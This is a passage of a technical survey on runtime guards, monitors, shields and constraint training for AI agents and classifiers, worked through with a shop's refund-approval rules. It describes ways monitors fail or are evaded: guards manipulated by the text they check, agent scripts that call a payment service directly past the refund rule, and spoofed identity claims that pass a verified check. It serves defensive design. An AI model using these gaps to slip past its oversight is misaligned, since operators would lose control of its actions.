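Most of the improvement came from the training data. A smaller model scored 26.7% before training, 33.3% after training on safety data alone and 75.4% after training on the generated policies. Letting the largest DynaGuard model reason before its verdict added only 0.6 points, so operators who need fast verdicts lose little by skipping the reasoning.

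The length of the rule list matters more. Hoover and colleagues found that an untrained model became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40. When they labelled their own training data, they had GPT-4o judge one rule at a time, because general models do that best. The shop should likewise give its guard only R3, not the whole staff handbook, when the guard checks a refusal.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models that reason about a developer's written policy before classifying a text. In OpenAI's own test with several policies at once, the larger model was right 46.3% of the time and GPT-5 43.2%, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard* explains that an answer counts only if the verdict is right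 for every policy, so these scores understate accuracy on individual policies. With ten policies and independent errors, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46%.

Reasoning about every message takes a lot of compute. Maginative reports that safety reasoning took up to 16% of OpenAI's total compute in some launches. TechInformed adds that classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks. Guards that read the rule are therefore most useful while a rule is new or changes often. *AdaGuard* (2026) lists several more such guards, including Qwen3Guard, which can return "controversial" as well as "safe" and "unsafe". The shop could send refusals labelled "controversial" to a member of staff.

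### Unfamiliar prompts

Guards often do much worse on prompts unlike those in public test sets. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten open guards on public prompts and on 145 new prompts written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall score, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. The paper gives separate results on the new prompts for nine of the guards, and none classified more than 51.0% of them correctly. A guard that blocked everything would have scored 93%, because 135 of the 145 new prompts called for a refusal.

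With so few new prompts, each score has a margin of error of about eight points, far too small to explain a 57-point drop. The guards may have seen the public prompts in training, or the new prompts may be harder, since Young chose styles that seemed likely to succeed. Either way, a published score poorly predicts how a guard will do on the shop's refusals.

Two guards answered the harmful request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses. Both are language models, so the text they check can lead them to do something other than classify it. Constrained decoding would prevent this failure by allowing only "pass" or "fail" as output, but the verdict could still be wrong.

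Reasoning may help guards to generalise. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) compared its guard, ARBITER, with others trained on the same data, using test data from elsewhere. ARBITER did best in five of six comparisons. However, new test data can still resemble the training data. *LPG* (2026) warns that DynaGuard has probably overfitted to the phrasing and order of rules in its benchmark, even though the test rules were new. The shop can check for this by rewording R3 several ways to see whether the verdicts change.

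### False alarms outnumber rare violations

Suppose the shop's guard reads a million messages, of which 100 break R3. It catches 95% of the violations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other messages:

$$0.95\times100=95\text{ true alarms},\qquad 0.001\times999{,}900\approx1{,}000\text{ false alarms}$$

Only 95 of the 1,095 alarms are real, or 8.7%, so a reviewer will read more than ten acceptable messages for every violation. On a test set with equal numbers of good and bad messages, 99.9% of the same guard's alarms would be real. The difference comes entirely from how rare violations are. If 1% of the million messages broke the rule, about 91% of the alarms would be real.

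For half the alarms to be real at the original rate, the shop would need a guard that wrongly flags only about one message in 10,500. Adding a second check is usually easier. If it keeps 95% of the true alarms and clears 95% of the false ones, about 90 true and 50 false alarms remain. In practice it would probably clear fewer of the false alarms, because the messages the first guard wrongly flagged are the ones that look most like violations.

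The harm from false alarms depends on what the guard does next. Having the agent rewrite 1,000 refusals unnecessarily in a million messages does almost no harm, but blocking 1,000 payments by mistake leaves customers waiting for money the shop owes them.

### When the model and the guard fail together

A guard also works behind a model that already follows the rule most of the time. The share of replies that break the rule and reach the customer is

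$$P(\text{model breaks the rule})\times P(\text{guard misses it}\mid\text{model breaks the rule})$$

Suppose the model breaks R3 in 1% of its replies and the guard missed 5% of violations in testing. If the two kinds of failure are independent, 0.05% of replies are violations that get through, or 500 in a million. But if the guard misses half of this model's violations, the figure is 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million.

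The agent's and the guard's failures are unlikely to be independent if the shop reuses the training grader as its runtime guard. Most violations that remain after training are ones this grader misses, even if it did well on the original test set. The shop should therefore measure the guard's miss rate on the trained agent's violations. Staff have to find these by reading a sample of the refusals that the guard passed.

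The same reasoning applies to two guards. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, and that the pair with the probe let fewer attacks through. They chose how to weight the two scores using the same data they used for evaluation, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, though a simple average did almost as well.

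### R2 as a trigger, a condition and a response

R2 needs none of these probabilities. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules about agents' actions. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response if all of them are true. In this form, R2 could read:

```
rule @identity_before_large_refund
trigger
    Refund
check
    amount_over_500
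    !identity_check_passed
enforce
    invoke_action(check_identity)
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". Each condition is a short Python function that looks at the proposed action and the record so far. When the agent proposes to refund $620 without a successful identity check, the monitor runs the check instead. If the check fails and the agent proposes the refund again, the conditions still hold, so the monitor intervenes again.

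AgentSpec can also stop the task, tell the model about the violation and ask for a different step, or ask the user for confirmation. Wang and colleagues illustrate confirmation with a bank transfer, where the user owns the money. In the shop, the user is a customer whose identity R2 is meant to establish, so staff would have to give the confirmation.

The researchers tested hand-written rules in three domains. For agents that write and run code, they used 750 risky instructions. In their results, the agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of those attempts. In two categories, with 58 attempts between them, the code did not contain the flaw that the instruction asked for. The rules flagged 91% of the remaining attempts. People who inspected the flagged programs judged 58 harmless and let them run.

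Without the rules, the household robot agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category, such as those likely to break something. With the rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. For self-driving cars, the rules prevented a violation in all eight scenarios tested. In every domain, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, so the results show how well a monitor enforces a known rule but are weaker evidence of how it handles risks that nobody has thought of.

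Rules written by a language model, OpenAI's o1, did less well. They caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. For household robots, 96% of the rules' interventions were justified, but the rules caught only 71% of the dangerous cases. Some rules were too narrow, covering only the files named in o1's examples. Others were too broad. For example, a rule meant to prevent harmful spills banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

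### Extracting rules from a policy document

AgentSpec needs someone to write each rule, whereas *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) starts from the policy document. GPT-4o extracts each policy, with its definitions and scope, and translates it into temporal logic. It then splits compound rules, rewrites vague ones and merges duplicates, and experts can correct the result. The system groups the rules by the action they govern, so when an agent proposes a refund, it retrieves only the rules about refunds.

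At runtime, ShieldAgent first has to establish the facts. It searches the record, asks small models yes-or-no questions and calls content-moderation tools until every condition in the relevant rules is true or false. A program then checks each rule. However, a broken rule does not automatically block the action. Some extracted rules will be wrong, and treating all of them as absolute would cause many false alarms, so each rule $r$ has a learned weight $\theta_r$. The system compares two situations, one with the action and one without it. The probability of each is proportional to

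$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_{r\ \text{satisfied}}\theta_r\Bigr)$$

Suppose R2 is the only relevant rule and has a weight of 3. Paying $620 without a check breaks it, and not paying satisfies it. The probabilities are $1/(1+e^3)=0.05$ with the payment and 0.95 without it, a difference of −0.90. If the shop sets the lowest acceptable difference at −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the payment. With a learned weight of 0.1, the difference is only −0.05, so ShieldAgent allows the payment. The final decision therefore treats the rules as soft constraints, even though they are written in logic. For a rule like R2, the shop should set the weight by hand or enforce the rule separately.

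Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of web agents under attack. It classified about 91% correctly and raised false alarms on 4.8% of safe runs. GuardAgent, the most accurate alternative on average, reached 83%. When ShieldAgent checked a live agent step by step on shopping tasks, the share of successful tasks that complied with policy rose from 46.8% to 65.3%, so more than a third still broke a policy.

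### Proving the policy program correct

A monitor is itself a program and can contain mistakes. Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, address this by proving the program correct before using it. A language model reads the written rule and produces a Python function that allows or denies an action, along with formal conditions on that function. The system asks the developer about ambiguities and runs automatic tests. Finally, a verifier tries to prove the statement

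$$\{C_{\text{pre}}\}\;p\;\{C_{\text{post}}\}$$

which means that whenever the conditions $C_{\text{pre}}$ hold before program $p$ runs, the conditions $C_{\text{post}}$ hold afterwards. For R2, $C_{\text{pre}}$ could say that the amount is a positive number. $C_{\text{post}}$ would say that if the amount is over $500 and no identity check has succeeded, the answer is "deny". If the proof fails, the verifier's error report goes back to the language model, which revises the program.

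The proof covers every input to the function but not how those inputs are produced. At runtime, a second call to a language model reads the agent's data and fills in the amount and the result of the identity check. If the customer writes "your colleague verified me last week" and the model records that as a successful check, the proven program will follow its rule and allow the refund. The shop can prevent this by taking both values directly from its own database.

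Miculicich and colleagues tested VeriGuard on attacks that try to make agents misuse their tools. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 51.9% of attacks succeeded without a defence and none did with VeriGuard. A plain language model given the same rules also stopped every attack, but it blocked more legitimate work, and the agent completed only 40.2% of its original tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. The experiment can't show how much the proof contributed, because successful attacks had fallen to zero before the researchers added that step.

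### Shields in reinforcement learning

Researchers who train robots and other controllers by reinforcement learning use a similar device, called a shield. It checks each action the controller proposes and replaces any that a rule forbids. If the shield is used during training, the controller can't take forbidden actions even while it explores. This matters much more for a robot working near people than for a refund agent that practises on simulated customers.

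An agent trained behind a shield can become dependent on it, as happened with the CASPER layer. If the shield replaces an unchecked refund with an identity check and the agent still earns full reward, nothing makes the agent less likely to propose unchecked refunds. A small penalty for each intervention would make the agent more likely to run the check itself.

A developer can also add a shield to a finished controller. Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026), in *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, did this for three controllers that stream video, manage network congestion and distribute jobs among servers. Their system, REGUARD, searches for realistic conditions $e$ in which the controller $\pi$ falls furthest behind the best available method $\pi_e^*$. It measures the gap in total reward $J$:

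$$R(e)=J(\pi_e^*;e)-J(\pi;e)$$

Searching for a large gap between achievable performance and the controller's performance, instead of for a low controller reward, excludes conditions in which every method would fail. REGUARD found conditions in which the controllers lost 43% to 64% of the achievable performance. It then compared their decisions with those of the method that had done well, and turned the differences into simple threshold rules. When no rule applies, the controller acts as before.

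One round of this closed 79% to 85% of the gap without harming normal performance. Training the congestion controller further on difficult conditions only partly fixed the failure and made the controller worse on ordinary traffic. REGUARD's rules improve performance but do not forbid anything outright, so they offer no guarantee like that of a monitor for R2. The shop could still use the search to find simulated cases where the agent does much worse than a simple written procedure, then add a rule for each recurring mistake.

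### Events and context that a guard misses

A guard can act only on events that reach it. AgentSpec's general checks run before an action, after its result and when the agent finishes. But if the shop's agent can run Python code, a whole program arrives as a single action. A script that calls the payment service directly would trigger the rule for running code but not the rule for refunds. Wang and colleagues inspect the program's text for suspicious commands, but acknowledge that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate. The check for R2 therefore belongs inside the payment service.

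The information a monitor does receive can be wrong or incomplete. The log may show a successful identity check that was for a different customer earlier in the same session, or it may record a timeout as a success. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes a robotic arm for removing space debris. Its runtime monitors detected faults that researchers had deliberately introduced, but some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. The equivalent precaution for the shop is to test the monitor against the live identity service, including failed and interrupted checks, before relying on it.

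Classifier guards make mistakes about context, both missing violations and flagging acceptable text. A guard that checks only the latest message may miss an insult that depends on the question before it. It may also flag "You entered the wrong order number", a fact the customer needs to fix the problem. Giving the guard the conversation helps with both errors, but it also lets the customer try to manipulate the guard through their messages.

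### Delay and half-finished transactions

AgentSpec's conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds to evaluate, in agents whose tasks took 10 to 25 seconds. *LPG* reports 258 milliseconds per check for the 4-billion-parameter DynaGuard model. ShieldAgent took 31 to 34 seconds per recorded run. Checking each of ten tool calls in a case would add at most 30 milliseconds with AgentSpec and about 2.6 seconds with DynaGuard.

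Checking a reply while the model writes it hides some of this delay, but the customer may have read part of it before the guard stops the rest. Refusals are short, so the shop can hold each one until the guard has checked all of it.

Blocking an action in the middle of a transaction can do more harm than the violation would. Suppose the agent cancels the order for the $620 tablet and then requests the refund, and the monitor finds no identity check. If the monitor only stops the agent, the customer has neither the tablet nor the money. One of o1's rules for self-driving cars had a similar fault. It made the car brake suddenly whenever an obstacle came within five metres, while the hand-written rule adjusted the distances for following, yielding and overtaking.

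Miculicich and colleagues measured how much the response to a violation matters, using the same attacks and agent as before:

| Response to a violation | Attacks that succeeded | Original tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| End the whole task | 0% | 0% |
| Block the action | 0% | 38.1% |
| Block only the offending tool call | 0% | 44.6% |
| Explain the violation and ask for a new plan | 11.9% | 62.1% |
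| Ask for a new plan and block the tool call | 0% | 63.3% |

An explanation alone let some attacks through because the agent could ignore it. Combining the explanation with a block kept successful attacks at zero and let the agent finish the most work. Explanations can also help with text. When Hoover and colleagues had DynaGuard explain each violation to a small model and ask it to try again, the model's accuracy on formatting instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%.

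For R2, the shop can avoid most half-finished cases by having the monitor require a successful identity check before the agent cancels any order worth more than $500. At that point, nothing has to be undone if the check fails. If a later step fails, the system should either reinstate the order or mark the refund as pending and pass the case to a staff member, with a record of the steps already taken.

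## Training and checking compared on the same rules

Researchers who test a constraint loss, a reward or a guard usually choose their own models, rules and test cases, so nobody can rank the methods by comparing published results. A fairer comparison applies training and checking to the same rules. For classifiers that choose one label from a fixed list, there is also a mathematical theory of when each method helps.

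Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*, developed this theory for a constraint loss and for output correction. Suppose the shop trains a classifier to suggest a decision on each return, with the rule that it must not approve a return after 30 days. Staff occasionally approve one anyway, and rightly, for instance because the courier delivered the parcel late. Three quantities matter for a classifier $f$:

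- $R(f)$, the risk, is the average probability that it gives to wrong decisions.
- $V(f)$ is the average probability that it gives to decisions the rule forbids.
- $V_{\text{true}}$ is the share of cases in which the correct decision is one the rule forbids.

### What a penalty gains and costs

Training with a penalty of weight $\rho$ looks for the classifier with the lowest $R(f)+\rho V(f)$. Call it $f_\rho$. Let $f_0$ be the classifier with the lowest risk and $f_\infty$ the one with the fewest violations. Wang and colleagues proved that

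$$R(f_0)\le R(f_\rho)\le R(f_0)+\rho\,\bigl(V(f_0)-V(f_\infty)\bigr)$$

The upper limit follows from the fact that $f_\rho$ has the lowest total, so $R(f_\rho)+\rho V(f_\rho)$ is at most $R(f_0)+\rho V(f_0)$. We get the limit by moving $\rho V(f_\rho)$ to the right side and replacing $V(f_\rho)$ with $V(f_\infty)$, since no classifier violates the rule less than $f_\infty$.

The last term is the bias. Suppose the most accurate classifier puts 10% of its probability on forbidden decisions and another classifier puts none there. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the penalty can raise the risk by up to 0.05. Wang and colleagues showed that this worst case can occur even when the rule has no true exceptions. The bias disappears if the most accurate classifier also has the fewest violations. The sepsis study, in which adding every rule at once made predictions much worse, may be an extreme case of this bias.

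In return, the penalty narrows the set of classifiers that training can end up with. The risk is never more than 1, so a similar argument gives

$$V(f_\rho)\le \frac1\rho+V(f_\infty)$$

If at least one classifier never breaks the rule, training with $\rho=20$ can only select classifiers with violations of 5% or less. Narrowing the choice leaves fewer classifiers that fit the training cases by luck, so accuracy on new cases should be closer to accuracy in training. The shop can use unlabelled records to narrow the choice, because measuring violations doesn't require knowing the correct decision.

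The benefit can be small. Wang and colleagues work through a linear classifier with $c$ labels, $m$ training cases and a rule that always forbids one label. Without the rule, their limit on the complexity of the set, which controls the gap between training and new cases, is $\sqrt{c/m}$. With the rule, it is

$$\frac12\left(\sqrt{\frac cm}+\sqrt{\frac{c-s}{m}}\right)$$

where $s$ depends on the size and spread of the inputs and is at most 1. For three labels, the limit falls by at most 9%, from $1.73/\sqrt m$ to $1.57/\sqrt m$. Both limits shrink as $m$ grows, so narrowing matters less when the shop has more labelled cases, whereas the bias doesn't shrink with more data.

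### When correction lowers the loss

Output correction leaves the classifier unchanged. It multiplies the probability of each forbidden decision by $e^{-\mu}$, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger $\mu$ makes the correction stronger, and an infinite $\mu$ makes the rule a hard constraint.

Suppose the classifier gives a total probability of $v$ to forbidden decisions in some case. Rescaling divides every probability by $1-v(1-e^{-\mu})$. If the correct decision is allowed, its cross-entropy loss therefore falls by $-\ln(1-v(1-e^{-\mu}))$, which is at least $v(1-e^{-\mu})$. If the correct decision is forbidden, the loss falls by the same amount but also rises by $\mu$. Averaged over all cases, the reduction in loss is

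$$\Delta(\mu)\ \ge\ V(f)\,(1-e^{-\mu})-\mu V_{\text{true}}$$

For a very weak correction, the reduction in expected loss is about $\mu(V(f)-V_{\text{true}})$. Each further increase in strength helps less than the one before, so if the first small step doesn't help, no larger one will. This gives the central theorem that some strength of correction lowers the expected loss if and only if the classifier violates the rule more often than the correct decisions do.

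If violations are 10% and true exceptions are 2%, the bound is highest where $0.10\,e^{-\mu}=0.02$, which gives $\mu=\ln5\approx1.61$. This strength divides the forbidden probabilities by five before rescaling and guarantees a reduction in loss of $0.10\times0.8-1.61\times0.02=0.048$. Strengths up to about 4.97 are guaranteed not to increase the loss. A hard constraint, however, gives the correct decision a probability of zero in 2% of cases, so the classifier always gets those cases wrong and the cross-entropy loss is infinite.

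A hard constraint never raises the loss if the rule has no true exceptions. R2 has none, because the shop has decided that no large refund may go out without an identity check. The shop knows the 30-day rule is wrong for late deliveries, so it would do better to write that exception into the rule than to choose how strongly to enforce the rule as it stands.

### Why the two methods treat violations differently

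Consider a late return that the shop should decline, and two classifiers:

| Classifier | Decline (correct) | Refer | Approve (forbidden) | Decline after hard correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.56 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.80 |

A is better than B without correction, and a penalty on violations increases its lead. Correction puts B ahead because most of B's error was on "approve", which the correction removes, while A still does not clearly favour either "decline" or "refer".

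Wang and colleagues express this in one formula for rules with no exceptions. Let $R_{\text{CE}}(f)$ be the average cross-entropy loss and $V_{\text{CE}}(f)$ the average of $-\ln(1-v)$, which is the semantic loss. The loss after hard correction is then

$$R_{\text{CE}}(f^{\infty})=R_{\text{CE}}(f)-V_{\text{CE}}(f)$$

A constraint loss penalises violations by adding a multiple of $V_{\text{CE}}$ to the training objective. Training a classifier for use with hard correction subtracts a multiple of $V_{\text{CE}}$ instead, because it treats a violation as an error that the correction will repair.

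The developer can add the correction only to a finished classifier or also apply it during training. In the 2005 work on linear models that Wang and colleagues extend, Punyakanok and colleagues called the first method "learning plus inference" and the second "inference-based training". With enough data, inference-based training reaches a loss at least as low as learning plus inference, because it can select classifiers like B. *HardNet* (2024), which describes a network with the constraints built in, similarly argues that adding shields after training often reduces performance because it separates learning from enforcement.

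Inference-based training can take a great deal of computation when a rule ties many outputs together, because it computes the correction at every training step. A developer can reduce this by using an approximation or by computing the correction exactly only every few steps. This training can also produce a classifier that is unsafe without its correction. If a software update removed the correction from B, the classifier would approve late returns about half the time.

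### When combining them helps

A penalty and a correction can complement each other, since the correction can repair some of the bias that the penalty introduces. Wang and colleagues proved that training with both gives a lower loss than ordinary training without either if the correction helps on its own and

$$\rho<\frac{V_{\text{CE}}(f_0)-\mu V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{CE}}(f_0^{\mu})}-1$$

Here $f_0$ is the classifier with the lowest cross-entropy loss, and $f_0^\mu$ is the same classifier after correction. If $f_0$ assigns 10% probability to forbidden decisions in every case, the true exception rate is 2% and the correction strength is $\ln5$, any penalty weight below about 2.3 meets the condition. With a hard correction and no exceptions, any penalty weight meets it. But every corrected classifier then has zero violations, so the penalty is the same for all of them and doesn't narrow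 the set.

A heavy penalty in training can make later correction useless for accuracy. Suppose some classifier never breaks the rule, and the correct decisions again break it 2% of the time. With $\rho\ge50$, the trained classifier breaks the rule at most $1/50$, or 2%, of the time. That is no more often than the correct decisions do, so by the central theorem no correction can lower the trained classifier's expected loss.

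These results concern the expected loss, which treats every wrong decision alike. The shop might accept a slightly less accurate classifier to avoid ever paying an unchecked customer. Only a hard correction or a guard removes the last violations. The theory also covers only the choice of a single label, so it is at best a guide for a language model that writes text and calls tools.

### 243 rules for road scenes

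*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) reports an early direct test on 22 videos of road traffic, each about eight minutes long. A video model draws a box around each road user or traffic light and chooses from 41 labels for what it is, what it is doing and where it is. The researchers wrote 243 rules, such as "a traffic light cannot be red and green at the same time" and "anything that is crossing is a pedestrian or a cyclist". The rules allow about five million of the roughly 2.2 trillion possible combinations of labels.

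The rule set included only rules that every human annotation in the dataset obeyed, so there were no true exceptions. In theory, a hard correction has its greatest advantage under these conditions. One sensible rule, that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at once, was excluded because some annotations wrongly broke it.

Researchers trained six video models without the rules. At every confidence threshold they used between 0.1 and 0.9, more than 90% of each model's predictions broke at least one rule. This figure makes the models look worse than they are, because a prediction counts as a violation if it breaks just one of 243 rules. If a model obeyed each rule 99% of the time and its failures were independent, it would obey all 243 in only $0.99^{243}=8.7\%$ of predictions and break 2.4 rules on average. The real predictions broke about two. Some violations are also omissions,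 since a box with no label above the threshold breaks the rule that every box must contain a road user or traffic light. But all six models also labelled some traffic lights both red and green.

The researchers then trained each model with three constraint losses, based on the Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product versions of fuzzy logic. Accuracy rose in 11 of the 18 combinations of model and loss, fell in six and stayed the same in one. None of the losses significantly reduced the share of predictions that broke a rule. There were so many rules that even if training had halved the failures on each, from 1% to 0.5%, about 70% of predictions would still have broken at least one.

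To correct outputs, the researchers used a logic solver that treats the rules as fixed and finds the set of label changes with the lowest total penalty. This took about a millisecond per prediction and removed every violation. The effect on accuracy depended on how they set the penalties. With equal penalties, the solver changed as few labels as possible, and accuracy fell for all six models. The researchers then raised the penalty for changing a label if the model was usually reliable on that label and confident in this case. With these penalties, accuracy never fell and sometimes rose slightly.

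The table gives accuracy as frame mean average precision, a standard score for finding and labelling objects in video, on a scale from 0 to 100. RCGRU was the most accurate of the six models:

| Method | RCGRU | Average of six models | Rules guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 30.78 | 29.57 | No |
| Łukasiewicz loss | 31.78 | 30.25 | No |
| Correction, fewest labels changed | 30.56 | 29.30 | Yes |
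| Correction, weighted by reliability and confidence | 30.78 | 29.64 | Yes |
| Łukasiewicz loss and weighted correction | 31.81 | 30.35 | Yes |

The loss produced nearly all the gain in accuracy, while only the correction provided the guarantee. Changing the fewest labels lowered accuracy, but this doesn't contradict the theory. In the theory, the correction rescales the model's probabilities, which a solver that only counts label changes ignores.

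The gains are small, and Giunchiglia and colleagues reported the best penalty weight and threshold for each combination, which makes the methods with more settings to try look better than they are. The finding that the losses left violations almost unchanged is more reliable.

### How the amount of labelled data changes the result

A later study on the same dataset varied how many labels the model could learn from. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained RCGRU with each fuzzy loss on 10% to 100% of the labelled data:

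| Training | 10% | 20% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 24.49 | 26.81 | 31.56 | 33.57 | 33.39 |
| Gödel loss | 26.34 | 30.76 | 32.71 | 34.39 | 32.16 |
| Łukasiewicz loss | 26.24 | 29.13 | 34.07 | 33.89 | 34.42 |
| Product loss | 24.53 | 26.96 | 31.66 | 34.06 | 33.34 |

The Gödel loss raised performance by almost four points with 20% of the labels but lowered it by more than a point with all of them. The theory would predict this if narrowing the set of models helps mainly when labels are scarce, while the bias remains however many labels there are. However, the pattern isn't perfectly regular, and the researchers reported results from the best epoch on the validation videos. With 10% of the data labelled, also applying the losses to another 10% without labels increased the largest gain over training without rules from 1.85 to 2.75 points.

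Training with this many rules takes a lot of memory and time. The standard way of computing the losses would have needed an estimated 100 GiB of graphics memory, and it could handle at most 40 rules on the researchers' 24 GiB card. Their own version used the fact that most rules involve only a few labels to handle all 243 in under 25 GiB. *ROAD-Waymo* (2024), which applied similar losses to a larger driving dataset, reports that the losses made training about 2.75 times slower.

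In *CCN+*, Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues used inference-based training on these rules, attaching their correcting layer to the network and adapting the training loss to it. *PiShield* reports that this raised accuracy on the road videos from 28.8 to 30.3, with every rule guaranteed to hold. That gain is somewhat larger than the average gain from combining a loss with a solver, but the experiments differ too much to attribute the difference to the method.

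### One specification for blocking and for training

For agents, Elkoussy and Perez used the same kind of specification to block tool calls and to train a model. They wrote 12 workflow templates, each at five levels of difficulty, that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools only did arithmetic, so a wrong answer could not come from missing knowledge of the world. Each task came with a set of weighted rules about which tools to call, in what order and with what inputs. The compliance score of a run is

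$$C=1-\frac{\text{total weight of the broken rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}$$

If R2 had a weight of 3 and a rule about looking up the order had a weight of 1, an agent that looked up the order but skipped the identity check would score 0.25. The score is therefore not a violation rate, and a run that scores 0.9 may still have broken the most important rule.

They ran seven language models in three settings. In the first, the models worked without a guard. In the second, the guard blocked a forbidden call and gave a warning, but let the call through if the model repeated it with the same inputs. In the third, it ended the run after three violations of the same rule. Average scores were:

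| Model | No guard | Block and warn | Block, then end the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 |

Blocking with a warning raised compliance for five of the seven models, and the share of correct answers rose by 1.9 percentage points on average. The two models whose scores fell had the highest scores without a guard. Elkoussy and Perez write that the strictest of the three settings was the worst for four models, but their table shows this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6.

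A guard could leave so many rules broken because it could block a wrong call but could not make the model take a step it had left out. Ending a run early also lowered the score, since each remaining step counted as missing. Models rarely repeated a blocked call, so allowing them to do so probably made little difference. For R2, a run that ends before any money moves is safe, even though it would score badly here. The score does reflect that the customer is still waiting.

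Without a guard, most failures were in the order of calls. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94.4% of runs but passed only 15.3% of the checks on overall order. R2 is meant to prevent these failures, which a test of final answers would miss.

For the training half of the study, Elkoussy and Perez used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. It practised on 300 simplified tasks by reinforcement learning. Half of the reward was the compliance score, a quarter was for the right answer, and a quarter was for similarity to a model solution. Training took about 317 hours on a single small machine. They then tested the model on the full benchmark and on separate sets of short tasks:

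| Test | Compliance before → after | Correct answers before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark | 0.562 → 0.775 | 13.4% → 57.2% |
| Benchmark tasks unlike any in training | 0.606 → 0.724 | 13.3% → 46.7% |
| Short tasks with unseen patterns | 0.628 → 0.803 | 7.7% → 46.2% |
| Short tasks with new tool names | 0.647 → 0.772 | 23.1% → 61.5% |

On the full benchmark, the average number of tool calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the original model had kept calling tools without making progress. The compliance score was both the training reward and a test measure, so its rise alone would be weak evidence. But correct answers also rose sharply, and these are exact numbers, which are hard to fake. The gains on unfamiliar tasks suggest that the model learned something general about following procedures. The trained model still solved none of the tasks that combined nested loops with branches.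 The result comes from one small model, and two of the tests had only 39 tasks each.

The rise of 0.21 from training isn't directly comparable with the average rise of 0.09 from blocking with a warning, because the seven guarded models didn't include the trained one and weak models had more room to improve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which started at 0.596, gained 0.27 from the guard alone. The study doesn't settle which method works better, but it shows that one specification can be used for both and that either method alone leaves many rules broken.

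### Rules for rare cases

Training minimises an average, so a rule that rarely applies has little influence on it. If 12 of 3,000 practice cases involve a refund over $500, breaking R2 in all 12 adds only 0.004 to the average violation.

Dai, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EndoGov*, studied this problem in medicine. Doctors sort patients with endometrial cancer into four risk groups, using guidelines in which some findings override others. For example, a tumour with a mutation in the POLE gene belongs in the low-risk group even if it looks aggressive under the microscope. Only 48 of the 541 patients in the main dataset had this mutation. A network trained on images and genetic data can be accurate on average and still rate these patients as high-risk, because the tissue's appearance outweighs the rare mutation.

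EndoGov applies the overrides outside the network. Separate components extract the evidence from images, genetic data and clinical records. A program then checks 12 rules in order of priority. If an override applies, the program's decision is final. Otherwise, it uses the ordinary guideline table, and a language model helps only with unclear cases. Overrides decided 279 of the 541 cases.

The table shows how often each system broke an override, measured on the 224 patients for whom EndoGov had detected that one applied:

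| System | Accuracy, all patients | Overrides broken |
|---|---|---|
| Best neural network | 90.4% | 6.4% |
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied to its answer | 52.9% | 0% |
| Rules alone | 80.0% | 0.93% |
| Rules, with a simple statistical model for other cases | 88.4% | 0% |
| EndoGov | 94.3% | 0.93% |

Applying the rules to GPT-4o's finished answers removed every violation but left nearly half of the patients in the wrong group. Rules can fix the cases they cover, but a weak model will still get others wrong. EndoGov's 0.93% was two patients, and both errors came from a faulty exception in the rule program. Both recurred with all three language models the researchers tried, as expected when the mistake is in the rules.

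The program can apply an override only if the evidence for that override reaches it. In a separate check of 212 patients who should have triggered one, the system missed 11. Six still ended up in the right group, so five (2.4%) got a wrong decision because of a missed trigger. On 95 patients from another dataset, EndoGov made 15 errors, all among the 20 patients whose tumour type it had misidentified. In 14 of the 15, it rated a high-risk patient too low. The reference labels for that dataset came from the same guidelines as the rules, so agreement with the labels is weak evidence that the decisions were medically right.

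Part of the gap between EndoGov and the networks is due to EndoGov's better information. When the researchers gave two of the networks the tumour's molecular type as an extra input, violations fell from 7.1% to 1.4% in one and from 7.8% to 3.3% in the other, although accuracy dropped to about 71% in both.

Dai and colleagues argue that constraint losses suit this problem poorly because they need enough training examples of the cases the rule covers. The argument is plausible, but their experiment doesn't test it because they didn't train a network with such a loss. In the sepsis study, careful rule training improved predictions even though only 4% of the training cases complied with the rules, which is evidence against the argument.

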